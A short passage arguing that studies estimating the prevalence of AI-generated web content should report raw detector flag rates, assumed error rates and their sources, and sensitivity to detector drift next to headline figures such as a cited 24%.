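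Alongside its corrected estimate, a prevalence study should publish the raw flagged share, the error rates it assumed and the collections those rates came from. It should also show how the estimate changes if the detector has become worse since those rates were measured. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* did this in its appendix, but the result should appear beside the headline figure of 24%, because most people who quote that figure won't read the appendix.
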